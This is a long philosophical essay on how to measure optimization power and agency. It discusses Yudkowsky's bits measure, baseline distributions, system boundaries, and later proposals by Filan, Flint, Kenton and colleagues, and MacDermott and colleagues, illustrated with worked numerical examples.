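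The physicist E. T. Jaynes tried to rescue the principle of indifference by requiring us to assign the same probabilities in any two problems where we have the same knowledge, so restating a problem in an equivalent form can't change the answer. In some cases only one distribution meets this condition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts that as progress.

Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, argues that Jaynes solves a restricted version of the problem instead of the one Bertrand posed. He also argues, more generally, that we can't apply indifference to a continuum until we have a measure that determines which sets of possibilities are the same size. For the cubes, that means deciding whether to measure by length, area or volume, which is what we wanted to use the principle to decide. *The Indifference Principle, its Paradoxes and Kolmogorov's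 Probability Space* argues that it is too early to reject the principle, because nobody has proved or disproved that some set of constraints would make it consistent.

Yudkowsky takes this measure as given, so Bertrand's paradox doesn't make his definition inconsistent. It does mean "random selection from the space" is undefined until someone supplies the measure. If we could see what the cube factory makes when nobody is trying to make the cubes large, its records would be a better source for the measure than the principle of indifference.

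### Differences that nobody cares about

Even with a baseline, we have to decide which differences between outcomes affect their rank. If we wanted the exact arrangement of atoms in one Toyota Corolla, that car would score far more bits than if we only wanted something that drives as well.

Yudkowsky uses preferences to decide which differences between outcomes count. In *Measuring Optimization Power* he imagines a switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. We don't know whether it is set to 1 or 0, but we can force it to 1. This removes our uncertainty about the switch, but the second law of thermodynamics requires at least as much uncertainty to appear somewhere else, for example in a photon of waste heat sent into space. We care a great deal about the switch and not at all about the photon, so by our preferences things have improved.

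In the formula, every state with the switch at 1 has the same rank, wherever the photon goes. If the switch had an even chance of being at 1 anyway, forcing it there counts as 1 bit of optimization. Distinguishing a thousand possible paths for the photon doesn't change this number, as long as the probabilities stay fixed.

The same act may be worth nothing to someone with different preferences. Suppose someone wants the photon to go left if the switch is at 1 and right if it is at 0. If we force the switch to 1 and the photon goes left or right with equal probability, she gets what she wants half the time, just as she would if both were left to chance. Yudkowsky argues that if our preferences didn't separate a few variables we care about from the rest, the second law of thermodynamics would prevent us from optimizing anything.

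This is a good reason to ignore the photon when we measure our own success. It also means the bits measure a result relative to somebody's preferences, and we can't always ask the system what it prefers.

### Inferring preferences from behaviour

We know that a taxi driver wants to reach the station quickly, but we have to infer an unfamiliar system's preference ordering from what it does, which makes it easy to cheat. *Measuring Optimization Power* gives the example of a coin flipped 30 times, producing a random-looking sequence. We could claim that some mind wanted exactly that sequence and rank it first among the 2^30 (about a billion) possible sequences. It would then score 30 bits, but we could have done the same with any other sequence.

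Yudkowsky's answer uses message length. If a system has preferences, describing them should let us give a shorter account of what it does. Reporting the 30 flips directly takes 30 bits, one for each flip. We could instead report that a mind wants a particular sequence and always gets it, but we would still need 30 bits to specify the sequence. If the claim about the mind takes another 10 bits (an invented figure), the message is 40 bits long, which is longer than the direct report.

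If the coin then repeats the whole sequence, a direct report of all 60 flips takes 60 bits, while the message about the mind still takes only 40. The supposed preference predicts the second run of flips, which we didn't use to infer it.

Even this isn't enough to show that the coin is an optimizer, because "the coin repeats itself every 30 flips" is an equally short description that doesn't mention a mind. Yudkowsky therefore adds that there must be no better description that avoids mentioning optimization. Like a chess program, the driver passes this test if we can predict where she will end up but not which turns she will take.

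He acknowledges that this test depends on the observer. A sufficiently powerful mind could predict the driver by modelling her brain as a machine, without referring to what she wants. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues more broadly that whether a system is an agent at all depends on arbitrary commitments, which it calls a reference frame. Message length somewhat limits those commitments. For any observer, an ordering that predicts where the driver will go next is better than one that only fits where she has been.

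In the comments on *Optimization*, the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that we could explain any behaviour as optimizing *some* preferences unless we start with a narrow enough range of possible preferences. He added that this seems to cause little trouble in practice. Yudkowsky replied that most things we call optimizers keep the same preferences for longer than we observe them, and that those of the same kind, such as humans, often want similar things. We can therefore use what we learn from one occasion or one person to make predictions about another.

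If we can choose any ordering of outcomes after seeing the result, with no penalty for complicated orderings, we can make every improbable result look highly optimized. The outcomes at least as good as x always include x itself, so the score of x can't exceed −log₂ P(x), and we can reach that maximum by ranking x above everything else. Scored this way, a thoroughly shuffled pack of 52 cards would get about 226 bits, whatever order the cards were in.

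Scoring a system against every possible goal and keeping the best score has the same fault. A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* suggested this method but noted that it would tend to rate everyone as a perfect optimizer for obeying the laws of physics.

Choosing the ordering after seeing the result weakens the evidence for optimization only to a limited extent if there are few orderings to choose from. Suppose we have 1,024 candidates and report whichever gives the highest score. The chance that an unoptimized result scores at least 20 bits is at most about one in a million for any one ordering, but may be as high as one in 1,024 for the best of them. A score of 20 bits can therefore be as weak a sign of optimization as 10 bits on an ordering chosen in advance. We can correct for this by subtracting the number of bits needed to specify the ordering. That number depends on the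 language we use, though universal priors are meant to reduce this problem.

Testing the ordering on new evidence is a better safeguard, but we can't do that when we have only one result from a system unlike any we have seen before. In that case, a high score may reflect how we chose the ordering more than it reflects the system.

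## How the baseline distribution changes the number of bits

Suppose a robot tidies a messy room. To score it, we need the probability that the room would have ended up at least as tidy without any optimization. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* takes this probability from a default distribution, which we can read as our beliefs about what happens if we don't act, or if we take some default action. In his version of the robot example, Matt MacDermott, one of the paper's authors, imagined being extremely confident that the room would be untidy without the robot, so he gave "tidy" a probability of 1/2,048. The robot therefore scores −log₂(1/2,048), or 11 bits.

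If the same robot is in a flat where a flatmate tidies the room half the time, the probability of a tidy room without the robot is 1/2, so the robot scores 1 bit for picking up the same clothes. If we instead take the baseline from everything we believe, including that the robot is in the room and never fails, the probability of a tidy room is 1, and the robot scores 0 bits.

"Without optimization" could mean at least five things. In this table, only the 1/2,048 figure comes from MacDermott, and the other probabilities are invented.

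| Baseline | What we suppose | Chance of a tidy room | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random outcome | "Tidy" and "untidy" are equally likely | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Random action | The robot sends random commands to its motors | 1/65,536 | 16 bits |
| World without the system | Nobody puts the robot in the room | 1/2,048 | 11 bits |
| Default action | The robot only vacuums, as it did when it was new | 1/8 | 3 bits |
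| An observer's beliefs | A visitor knows about the robot but thinks it fails a quarter of the time | 3/4 | 0.42 bits |

Random commands do worse than no robot, because a robot that lurches about knocks things over. If we add "wrecked" as a third outcome, worse than untidy, a robot that stands still and leaves the room untidy will score above zero on this baseline, because it hasn't broken anything. The default action depends on what we regard as normal for the robot. If we chose standby as the default instead of vacuuming, the score would go back up to about 11 bits.

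*Towards Measures of Optimisation* adds in a footnote that the default could even describe our beliefs before we act. This would compare the room in the evening with how it was in the morning. A robot that spends all day clearing up after three children might then score nothing, because the room was already tidy in the morning. Without the robot, the room would have been a mess by noon.

### When two actions change places

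Using the same baseline for every system doesn't make the choice of baseline harmless, because it can affect which of two actions scores higher.

Changing the baseline can't reverse which of two actions scores higher when both have certain results and we rank the results in the same way. If "spotless" is better than "tidy", every outcome at least as good as "spotless" is also at least as good as "tidy". The baseline probability of an outcome at least as good as "spotless" therefore can't exceed that of an outcome at least as good as "tidy", so "spotless" never scores lower. The two scores are equal if the baseline gives no probability to outcomes that rank below "spotless" but at least as high as "tidy".

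When an action's outcome is uncertain, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* scores the action by its expected optimization power. This is the average of the possible outcomes' scores, each weighted by the outcome's probability under that action. Suppose there are three outcomes, "worst", "middle" and "best". One action always leads to the middle outcome, and another is equally likely to lead to the worst or the best.

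If the baseline makes all three outcomes equally likely, the middle outcome scores log₂(3/2), or 0.58 bits. The best scores log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, and the worst scores 0, so the gamble averages 0.79 bits, more than the certain result. But if the baseline probabilities are 90%, 5% and 5%, from worst to best, the middle outcome scores log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, and the best scores log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits. The gamble then averages 2.16 bits, less than the certain result. The last column of the table gives the average score of a system that leaves the result to the baseline.

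| Baseline (worst, middle, best) | Certain middle | Even gamble | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% | 0.58 bits | 0.79 bits | 0.72 bits |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.75 bits |
| 90%, 5%, 5% | 3.32 bits | 2.16 bits | 0.38 bits |
| 5%, 90%, 5% | 0.07 bits | 2.16 bits | 0.28 bits |

The gamble always scores half as much as the best outcome. The certain result therefore wins when the middle outcome scores more than half as much as the best, which happens when

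P(middle or best)² < P(best)

With equal probabilities, the left side is 4/9 and the right side is 1/3, so the gamble wins. With 90%, 5% and 5%, the left side is 0.01 and the right side is 0.05, so the certain result wins.

Someone should take the middle outcome if they think it is nearly as good as the best, and gamble if they think it is hardly better than the worst. A preference ordering doesn't include how much better one outcome is than another, so the score has to use how rare the outcomes are under the baseline instead. As a result, the middle outcome is worth 37% as much as the best in the first row and 77% as much in the third, although nobody's preferences have changed.

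A solution's rarity can be a very poor substitute for its value. A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* describes a problem in which solutions have values between 0 and 1, and half of them score at least 0.99. One bit of optimization is enough to reach 0.99, and another 100 bits can add at most 0.01.

The last column also shows that a system can have a positive score without doing anything. With equal probabilities, leaving things to chance averages 0.72 bits, which is more than a system scores by always producing the middle outcome. If the outcomes vary continuously, the baseline always averages 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 bits. A high score can also come from luck alone. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* mentions fair roulette, which intelligence cannot influence. A gambler who wins on a single number, on a wheel with 37 pockets, scores 5.2 bits.

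### What counts as a random try

The number of bits depends on what we count as a random try, a question Stuart Armstrong raised in *How to measure optimisation power*. One option is to pick from equally likely outcomes. Another is to randomize the steps that lead to an outcome.

Suppose the taxi driver who knows eight routes to the station takes the fastest one. If a random try means picking one of those eight routes, she scores 3 bits. But suppose the fastest route passes 12 junctions where she could turn left, turn right or go straight on, and no other sequence of turns is as fast. If a random try means choosing a direction at random at every junction, its chance of success is one in 3¹², or one in 531,441, so she scores about 19 bits. The second score is higher because it compares her with a driver who doesn't know where she is going, rather than one who already knows how to get to the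 station.

People tend to use something like the more knowledgeable driver as their baseline. Yudkowsky suggests in *Measuring Optimization Power* that an obvious solution doesn't impress us because our minds find it without noticeable effort, so we treat it as likely from the start. The same solution might be very hard for a chimpanzee or a snail to find. He thought this was one reason people in 2008 could say there had been no progress in artificial intelligence. They compared programs with what any person finds obvious, and a program can do far better than random noise and still do worse than that.

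*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* discusses a shortcut for representing preferences as numbers, which gives the least preferred state a 0, the next a 1, and so on. It calls this an "unjustified hack" and compares it to using a uniform distribution to represent Knightian uncertainty, where we have no probabilities to assign.

A baseline of random answers can also give the same score to an easy problem and a very hard one. Another commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* compares subtraction with finding values for the variables in a logical formula that make it true. Suppose the answer to the subtraction is one of 2³⁰ numbers, and the formula has 30 true-or-false variables and exactly one solution. A random guess is equally likely to be right in both cases, so either answer scores 30 bits. But any pocket calculator can subtract, while nobody knows a method that solves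 all such formulas efficiently as they get longer. The commenter concludes that we can learn little about how sophisticated an algorithm is from the chance of succeeding by luck.

We could try to separate the two problems by drawing short programs at random instead of answers. Some of these programs would subtract, so the score for subtraction would fall. But a program that solves the formula by trying every combination is also short, though slow, so we would have to limit the running time as well. The scores would then depend on that limit and on the programming language. Yudkowsky's suggestion of measuring plans against "the space of all possible plans" also leaves a choice open, since someone has to decide how likely each plan is.

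### Tacos in Berkeley and in the desert

One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argues that finding the default distribution is the entire problem. Tacos are easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, so a good measure should score a taco higher in the desert. If we give "has a taco" a baseline probability of, say, 1/4 in Berkeley and one in a million in the desert, the scores are 2 bits and about 20 bits. But we chose those probabilities because we already knew where tacos are hard to get, which is close to what we wanted to measure.

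We could try to avoid this circle by observing what happens to people who aren't looking for tacos. The result depends heavily on whether the baseline is doing nothing or acting at random. Someone who sits on a bench all day won't get a taco in Berkeley or in the desert, so a baseline of doing nothing makes Berkeley look almost as hard as the desert. People who wander and buy whatever food they find will sometimes buy a taco in Berkeley but almost never in the desert. Recording what they buy would give us different baselines for the two places without requiring us to judge difficulty first. But we would still have to decide that wandering and buying food is the right kind of random behaviour, and someone who wandered without any money would give us a different number.

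The same commenter imagines two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Both take the same effort to press, but the best possible world scores vastly more bits if we compare it with all possible worlds. Much of this oddity disappears if the baseline is pressing one of the two buttons at random. The best possible world then scores 1 bit, and the taco scores 0 because both results are at least as good as a taco. But this score leaves out the work of getting into a room with such a button, which may have been the hard part.

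### Knowledge of the optimizer

Another objection in the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* is that a system seems to become less of an optimizer as we learn more about it, so that for someone who knew everything, nothing would be an optimizer. For example, if I write a search program and know where it will end up, its result doesn't surprise me at all.

A reply in the same discussion is that the bits describe how surprised we would be if there were no optimizer, whether or not we believe there is one. Knowing that the robot works removes our surprise at the tidy room, but the room would still have had only a 1/2,048 chance of being tidy without it. Extra knowledge can even raise the robot's score, from 11 bits to 12 if we learn that the chance was really 1/4,096.

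This answers the objection as the commenter put it, but complete knowledge still causes a problem. The flatmate tidies half the time, but if we knew everything that affects whether he tidies on a particular Tuesday, and those facts determined the outcome, the baseline probability for that day would be 1 or 0. The robot's score would then be 0 bits or infinitely many. MacDermott rules out probabilities of 0, but that only makes the score very large instead of infinite. We got 1 bit because we grouped that Tuesday with other days on which the flatmate might or might not have tidied.

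This closely resembles the single-case problem for reliabilism, except that the circumstances of the baseline take the place of the process type. To get an intermediate number of bits, we therefore have to leave out some of what we know, or could know, about the case.

To construct the baseline, we must also set aside our beliefs about the optimizer and keep the rest. This is harder for the taxi driver than it seems for a robot, which we can imagine carrying out of the room. A passenger new to the town doesn't know which way she will turn at the next junction, but he expects to reach the station in good time either way, because he thinks she will choose her later turns accordingly. If he takes the baseline from these expectations, her arrival is almost certain under that baseline and she scores close to 0 bits.

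To give her any credit, he has to imagine that her turns have nothing to do with the station, while keeping his beliefs about the streets, traffic and car the same. He can do this because he already knows that she is the one finding the way. A general procedure for constructing baselines would also have to identify the optimizer before removing it. If so, we can use the score to test a suspected optimizer but not to find unknown ones, because we wouldn't know what to leave out of the baseline.

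We also have to match outcomes between the two worlds. A tidy room with a robot in the corner isn't quite the same state as a tidy room without one, so we have to treat them as the same outcome "apart from the robot". This is harmless for a room, but removing a national government to score it would change so much that we might struggle to say which outcomes in the two worlds correspond.

### Fixing the baseline by experiment

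MacDermott offers a way to avoid imagining other worlds. We set up a messy room, put the robot in it and record what happens. Then we set up the room the same way, leave the robot out and record what happens. The runs without the robot give us the baseline.

This is an improvement, partly because it separates the effect of the robot from the kind of home that has one. People who never bought a robot may have decided against it because they like tidying. If 40% of the rooms in their homes were tidy, using those homes as the baseline would imply that the robot contributes log₂(1/0.4), or 1.3 bits. But if we took the robot away from an owner who hates tidying, the room might be tidy only once in 2,048 days, which would mean the robot contributes 11 bits in that home. An experiment that removes robots at random from the homes that have them would reveal this.

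The experiment gives an answer only after we decide which runs count as "the same". If we reproduced every detail that affects the result, all the runs without the robot would end the same way, again giving zero or infinite bits. So we have to let something vary. Suppose half of our control rooms have the flatmate who tidies every other day, and in the other half the chance of a tidy room is 1/2,048. About a quarter of the control rooms end up tidy, so the robot scores 2 bits. This average is correct but describes neither kind of home, just as the truth-ratio of "seeing" describes neither a careful look nor a glimpse at dusk.

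We also have to decide what the control rooms contain instead of a robot. We could leave them empty, put in a robot that is switched off, or give the owner the price of the robot to spend on a cleaner. Medical researchers face a similar choice when they compare a new drug with a placebo or with the best existing treatment. Both comparisons are useful, and a drug may do well in one and badly in the other. We don't call medical trials subjective for this reason, but a result means little until we know what the drug was compared with. The same seems true of optimization power, since we have to choose the comparison ourselves before an experiment can make a score objective.

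We also can't measure large scores directly. If we ran 3,000 control rooms and none ended up tidy, we could be about 95% confident that the chance of a tidy room was below one in 1,000. We could then say that the robot had achieved at least 10 bits, but we couldn't tell 11 bits from 50. At 100 bits, we would need about 10³⁰ runs without the robot to expect even one tidy room. We have to calculate the baseline for such scores from a theory of how the room behaves, and an error in the theory could change the answer by many bits. We have no control runs for something that has happened only once, such as the evolution of life on Earth.

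### Bits and evidence for an optimizer

Yudkowsky wrote in *Measuring Optimization Power* that his measure "plugs directly into Bayesian updating", the standard way to revise probabilities given evidence. The commenter who pointed out that a 10-bit result can be evidence *against* an optimizer thought this claim seemed to repeat a common mistake about p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if some hypothesis, such as "this drug does nothing", is true. Optimization power is a p-value in different units. The customary threshold of 0.05 corresponds to 4.3 bits, and 10 bits corresponds to a p-value of about 0.001.

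Bayesian updating uses a likelihood ratio instead:

P(this result, given an optimizer) ÷ P(this result, given no optimizer)

Optimization power depends on a tail probability, which includes all the better results that didn't happen, while the likelihood ratio depends only on the observed result. The likelihood ratio also requires a second distribution, which describes what an optimizer would have achieved.

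The commenter allowed that the measure might work if an optimizer is equally likely to achieve any number of bits. Suppose that outcomes vary continuously and that an optimizer is equally likely to score anywhere from 0 to 20 bits. The probability of a score between 10 and 11 bits is 1/1,024 − 1/2,048 = 1/2,048 without an optimizer and 1/20 with one. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2,048/20, which means the score is about 102 times as likely if there is an optimizer. Each further bit doubles this ratio, so higher scores are stronger evidence of an optimizer. But a score between 3 and 4 bits has a ratio of 16/20, or 0.8, which makes it weak evidence against an optimizer even though the score is positive.

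MacDermott's room is a special case in which the two approaches agree, because "tidy" is the better of only two outcomes, which leaves no better results to include in the tail, and the robot is certain to achieve it. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2,048 in the original room and 2 in the flat with the flatmate. A tidy room is very strong evidence of a robot in the first case and hardly any in the second, and a visitor who doesn't know whether there is a flatmate can't tell which case she is in by looking at the room.

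## How the boundary of the system changes what is credited to it

We measure what a tidying robot achieves by comparing a room that has the robot with one that doesn't. This works because everyone agrees where the robot ends and the room begins. Many other systems have no obvious boundary, and their scores depend on where we draw it.

Yudkowsky's example in *Measuring Optimization Power* is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. He observes that Deep Blue has to optimize each game separately, while its programmers had to build it only once. Suppose random legal moves would beat a certain opponent once in 2²⁰ games, so that each win is worth 20 bits. The probabilities of independent results multiply, so their bits add, and 100 wins are worth 2,000 bits. If we instead treat the program as a single achievement, and one in 2⁵⁰⁰ programs of that length plays at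 least as well, the programmers get 500 bits no matter how many games it wins.

These scores differ partly because they are for different outcomes. If we score the programmers for the 100 wins, they get 2,000 bits too, assuming that without them there would have been only random moves. The program and its programmers then each get full credit for the same wins, so we can't add their scores. If we instead treat the finished program as part of the surroundings, we would expect its next win anyway, so nobody gets credit for it.

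Weatherson points out that processes of different lengths can end in the same belief. The same is true of optimization, since one win is the end of both a search that took minutes and a project that took years.

Adding up the bits also makes a system look stronger the more often we use it. A robot that solves a puzzle with eight equally likely states scores 3 bits. If someone scrambles the puzzle and the robot solves it again, it scores another 3 bits, although it is no better at puzzles than before. We could report the average score per attempt instead, but then we have to decide whether an attempt at chess is a move, a game or a match.

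The same question arises about people and their wealth. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay asked what distinguishes optimization power from wealth, which also lets people achieve unlikely goals. Suppose a woman wants a new phone and buys one. If we count her money as part of her surroundings, the baseline is someone equally rich who isn't looking for a phone. If such a person gets a new phone on one day in 64, the woman scores 6 bits. If we count her money as part of the optimizer, the baseline must exclude the money too, and the chance might fall to one in 16,384, which would give her 14 bits.

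Another commenter described wealth as a way of outsourcing intelligence, because the buyer relies on engineers who know how to design a phone. That seems right, but we still have to decide whether the engineers' work counts as the buyer's. Yudkowsky answered that he didn't equate intelligence with raw bits.

### Injuries to the brain and to the nerves

In 2012, an online discussion of a proposal by Alex Altair turned to a measure based on what an agent could have done. For each of the agent's options, we work out its expected utility, which is the average value of its possible consequences, weighted by their probabilities. The score is then

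(expected utility of the chosen option − average over all options) ÷ standard deviation over all options

The options are the different signals that could leave the agent's brain. One commenter liked this definition because it doesn't lower paralysed people's intelligence scores merely because they can't raise an arm. Another objected that this is true only if the injury is in the nerves or muscles, since a brain injury can lower the score.

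To see why, suppose three hospital patients each want a nurse, and each patient's brain can send any of four signals. In an uninjured patient, one signal makes the patient press the call button (worth 10), one makes the patient shout (worth 4), and two do nothing useful. These values are invented.

| Patient | Value of each signal | What she does | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No injury | 10, 4, 0, 0 | Presses the button | 1.59 |
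| Injured nerve | 0, 4, 0, 0 | Shouts | 1.73 |
| Injured brain | 10, 4, 0, 0 | Shouts | 0.12 |

The two injured patients can do the same things. But the third patient's arm would move if the right signal left her brain, so she loses credit for not sending it. If we moved the boundary inward to exclude the damaged part of her brain, the button would no longer be among her options, and her score would rise to 1.73.

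A defender of the measure replied that having less freedom doesn't make a prisoner less intelligent, so a measure of optimization should ignore some limits and not others. This is a good reason to ignore the prison walls, but it is less clear why the edge of the brain should separate a patient's ability from her circumstances, especially if the damaged area only passes on decisions that the rest of her brain has made.

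### Credit for a part of a system

In *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (2018), Daniel Filan criticises definitions on which a system optimizes something to the extent that there is much more of it than there would be if the system were absent or did something random. He counts Yudkowsky's definition among them. His first counterexample, from the researcher Abram Demski, is a water bottle's cap. If an open bottle had a 1/1,024 chance of still being full after a month, the cap would score 10 bits for keeping the water in. But the cap is just a rigid object made by someone who wanted the water to stay there.

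Filan admits that this isn't a very strong objection to Yudkowsky, who would say that "a rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description of the cap than "an optimizer". But Filan is uneasy about that answer, because an optimizer might also be easy to predict from its source code.

His second counterexample is his own liver, which is too complicated for such a short description. Without it he would die and earn nothing, so his bank balance is much higher with it. Yet it would be strange to conclude that his liver is optimizing his bank balance.

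One reader suggested that the cap and the liver are both "downstream" from real optimizers, namely the cap's designer and natural selection. Filan replied that this would also make the earth's crust downstream from an optimizer of the number of Holiday Inns. Another reader suggested that because the liver affects Filan's income only by keeping him healthy, we should regard it as optimizing his health. But we could also say that it affects his health only by removing certain substances from his blood, so we would need a rule for when to stop.

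Filan later realised that the comparison can also fail to recognise an optimizer. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, he adapts a kind of thought experiment that philosophers use to argue that someone can be responsible for an action even if she couldn't have done otherwise. In the usual version, she acts by her own choice, but someone else was ready to make her do it if she hadn't. We can do the same with the tidying robot by adding a second robot that starts work only if the first one fails. If we take away the first robot, the room still ends up tidy, so the first robot scores 0 bits even though it did all the work. The second also scores 0, because taking it away changes nothing. If we draw the boundary around both robots, they score 11 bits together.

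So the scores of the parts can add up to less than the score of the whole, as with the two robots, or to more, as with Deep Blue and its programmers. We can't first score each part and then use those scores to decide where the optimizer is.

### Optimizing systems without an optimizer

Alex Flint proposed that we stop looking for the optimizer. In *The ground of optimization* (2020), he considers the whole system, including both the thing that seems to do the optimizing and the thing it works on. His definition has four parts:

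- The configuration space contains every state that the whole system could be in.
- The target configuration set contains the states that the system tends to reach.
- The basin of attraction is a larger set of states from which the system tends to reach a target.
- The system is robust if it still tends towards the same targets when something disturbs it on the way.

One of Flint's examples is a computer that calculates the square root of two by starting with a guess and repeatedly correcting it. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it still arrives at 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone changed an important number halfway through. Similarly, if someone takes down some walls of a half-built house overnight, the builders put them back. Billiard balls are different, because moving one changes where they all come to rest.

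Since Flint doesn't divide the system, he doesn't have to decide whether the optimizer includes the builders' tools or lunch. He thinks that for some systems the division makes no sense. A tree grows towards its full size and recovers from losing branches, but no part of it, not even its DNA, does the optimizing while the rest is optimized. DNA can do nothing without the cell around it, and cells can do very little without the tree. Flint treats the liver in the same way. Asking whether it is *the* optimizer is like asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting, because the liver is a necessary part of an optimizing system, made up of the person and the economy, that tends towards a high bank balance.

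The simplest optimizing system Flint describes is a ball in a valley. It rolls to the bottom from anywhere in the valley, and if someone pushes it back up the slope, it rolls down again. Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. This makes the system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier that would otherwise stop it. But it also makes the system fragile in a new way, since a tiny change to the robot's memory might switch it off or make it carry the ball to the highest point instead.

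We still have to choose which kinds of change to consider, how large they can be, and how long to watch. The ball recovers from changes in its position and speed, but not in its shape, since a cube wouldn't roll. It recovers from a small push, but not from one that sends it over the rim into the next valley. It may not have reached the bottom after one second, and after a million years the valley may be gone. Flint accepts that every closed system eventually runs down, and suggests that we either assume an outside source of power or ask only what happens up to some time T.

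A reviewer of the essay argues that the condition about disturbances is redundant. If the ball reaches the bottom from anywhere in the valley, it will also reach it after any push that leaves it in the valley. This seems right, provided the pushes eventually stop. Choosing how large a disturbance to allow is then part of choosing the basin.

The target set must also be small compared with the basin, so we need a way to measure both. Suppose the valley is 1,024 metres wide and we want the ball to end up in the central metre. If every starting position is equally likely, reaching the target counts as 10 bits of optimization. If the ball usually starts within two metres of the centre, reaching the target counts as only about 2 bits. Flint's definition removes the boundary around the optimizer, but we would still need a baseline distribution to measure optimization in bits.

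It gives a sensible verdict on the bottle cap. If the targets are all the arrangements in which the water is inside the bottle, the basin contains exactly those arrangements. The water doesn't move from a larger set into a smaller one, and a molecule that gets out has no tendency to return. Flint concludes that the bottle, cap and water are not an optimizing system.

The verdict changes if we choose another target. Suppose the target is for the water to lie still at the bottom of the closed bottle after we shake it. The water will settle there from almost any arrangement inside the bottle, and will do so again if we shake it again. The bottle, cap and water are now an optimizing system, and the cap is a necessary part of it, because shaking an open bottle would spill the water. Flint could accept this, since the case is much like the ball in the valley. But with either target, we still can't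 tell whether the *cap* is an optimizer.

### A causal test for agents

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that Flint leaves open which part of an optimizing system is the agent, and they propose to find out by experiment. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently. By this test, a bottle cap is not an agent, and neither is a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe, because the rock wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

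They illustrate the method with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand one with probability 0.1. The mouse chooses a direction, but the floor is icy and it slides the opposite way a quarter of the time. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. If it chooses left, the chance is 30%. The test then has three parts:

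1. Change how the world works, for example by usually putting the cheese on the left, and give the mouse a chance to learn about the change. See whether its policy changes.
2. Make the mouse's choice have no effect on where it goes. If its policy no longer responds to the position of the cheese, it was responding because of what its choice could achieve. The choice is then a decision.
3. Make the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets the cheese. If its policy no longer responds to changes in the ice, its position was only a means. Getting the cheese is the goal if the mouse responds to changes in where the cheese is for its own sake, and not because of some further result.

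Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies the decisions, the goals and the agents they belong to, assuming, among other things, that agents always choose optimally and that we can change how each variable depends on the others. The procedure is a stronger test than observing that a result is improbable, because it distinguishes a system that adapts from one that happens to suit its surroundings.

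Whether a system counts as adapting depends on how much of its history we include. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. The thermostat does not adapt, so it is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the heater, they would have made a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. The same goes for most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Training in a different environment would produce a different policy, but the policy usually stays fixed once training ends.

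Deep Blue is probably similar. If the rules of chess changed so that the checkmated player won, the program would keep trying to checkmate its opponents until someone rewrote it. Its programmers would adapt, and so would the program and programmers considered as one system. The causal test gives a clear result for each boundary, but we still have to choose a boundary.

The level of detail can also change the number of agents. In an actor-critic system, the critic predicts the reward for each possible action, and the actor uses those predictions to choose an action. Kenton and colleagues find two agents, because the actor aims for a high prediction and the critic aims for an accurate one. If they leave out the critic and its predictions, they find a single agent that aims for reward. They regard both descriptions as accurate. A third description, in which only the critic is an agent, is wrong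 and suggests that the system has no incentive to influence the reward, although it has one.

The method also fails to separate a human and a robot that share a goal. It groups decisions by the goals they serve, so it assigns all of the human's and robot's decisions to one agent.

Someone has to choose the variables before the experiments start. Kenton and colleagues use a thermometer to show how this choice can matter. A designer draws a blueprint, someone builds a thermometer from it, and the reading is either correct or not.

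| Variables included | Decision | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

In the second row, the thermometer counts as a decision because its designers would have made it differently if people measured temperature on another scale. In the third, it becomes the goal because the model leaves out everything the thermometer is used for. Each verdict is reasonable given the variables, and Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables are included. They advise including the parts of the world that we care about and know how to measure and change. This advice is sensible, but it leaves the choice of variables to the investigator.

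### Degrees of goal-directedness and the place of the optimizer

The causal test determines only whether something is an agent. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) instead give a score, which measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a goal, with whatever degree of skill fits best, than by assuming that it chooses at random. A mouse that sees which of two squares holds the cheese scores 1 bit if it always goes to that square, and about 0.28 bits if it goes there 80% of the time.

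This score also depends on which variables we treat as the system's possible goals. If we include its own actions, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score, because its goal could be to act exactly as it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that scoring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would tell us little. If we include only effects on the outside world, we may leave out the variable the system is pursuing and get a misleadingly low score. They suggest that looking inside a system might eventually show which variables it is pursuing. Filan also wanted a definition based on a system's internal workings, though in a later review of his essay he knew of none that avoided his counterexamples.

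Altair's research group, Dovetail, separates the question of whether a system optimizes from the question of where the optimizer is. Its page *Optimization* defines an optimizing system as one that moves up a given ordering of its states. The page uses "optimization power" for the amount of optimization per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics. On that usage, if Deep Blue wins two games a day at 20 bits each, its power is 40 bits a day, no matter how many days it plays.

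*Order-theoretic optimization*, also by Dovetail, explains that the definition needs only two orderings, one of states and one of moments in time. Nobody has to prefer the later states, so a ball rolling downhill qualifies. To compare how strongly two systems optimize, we usually need more, such as a probability for each state.

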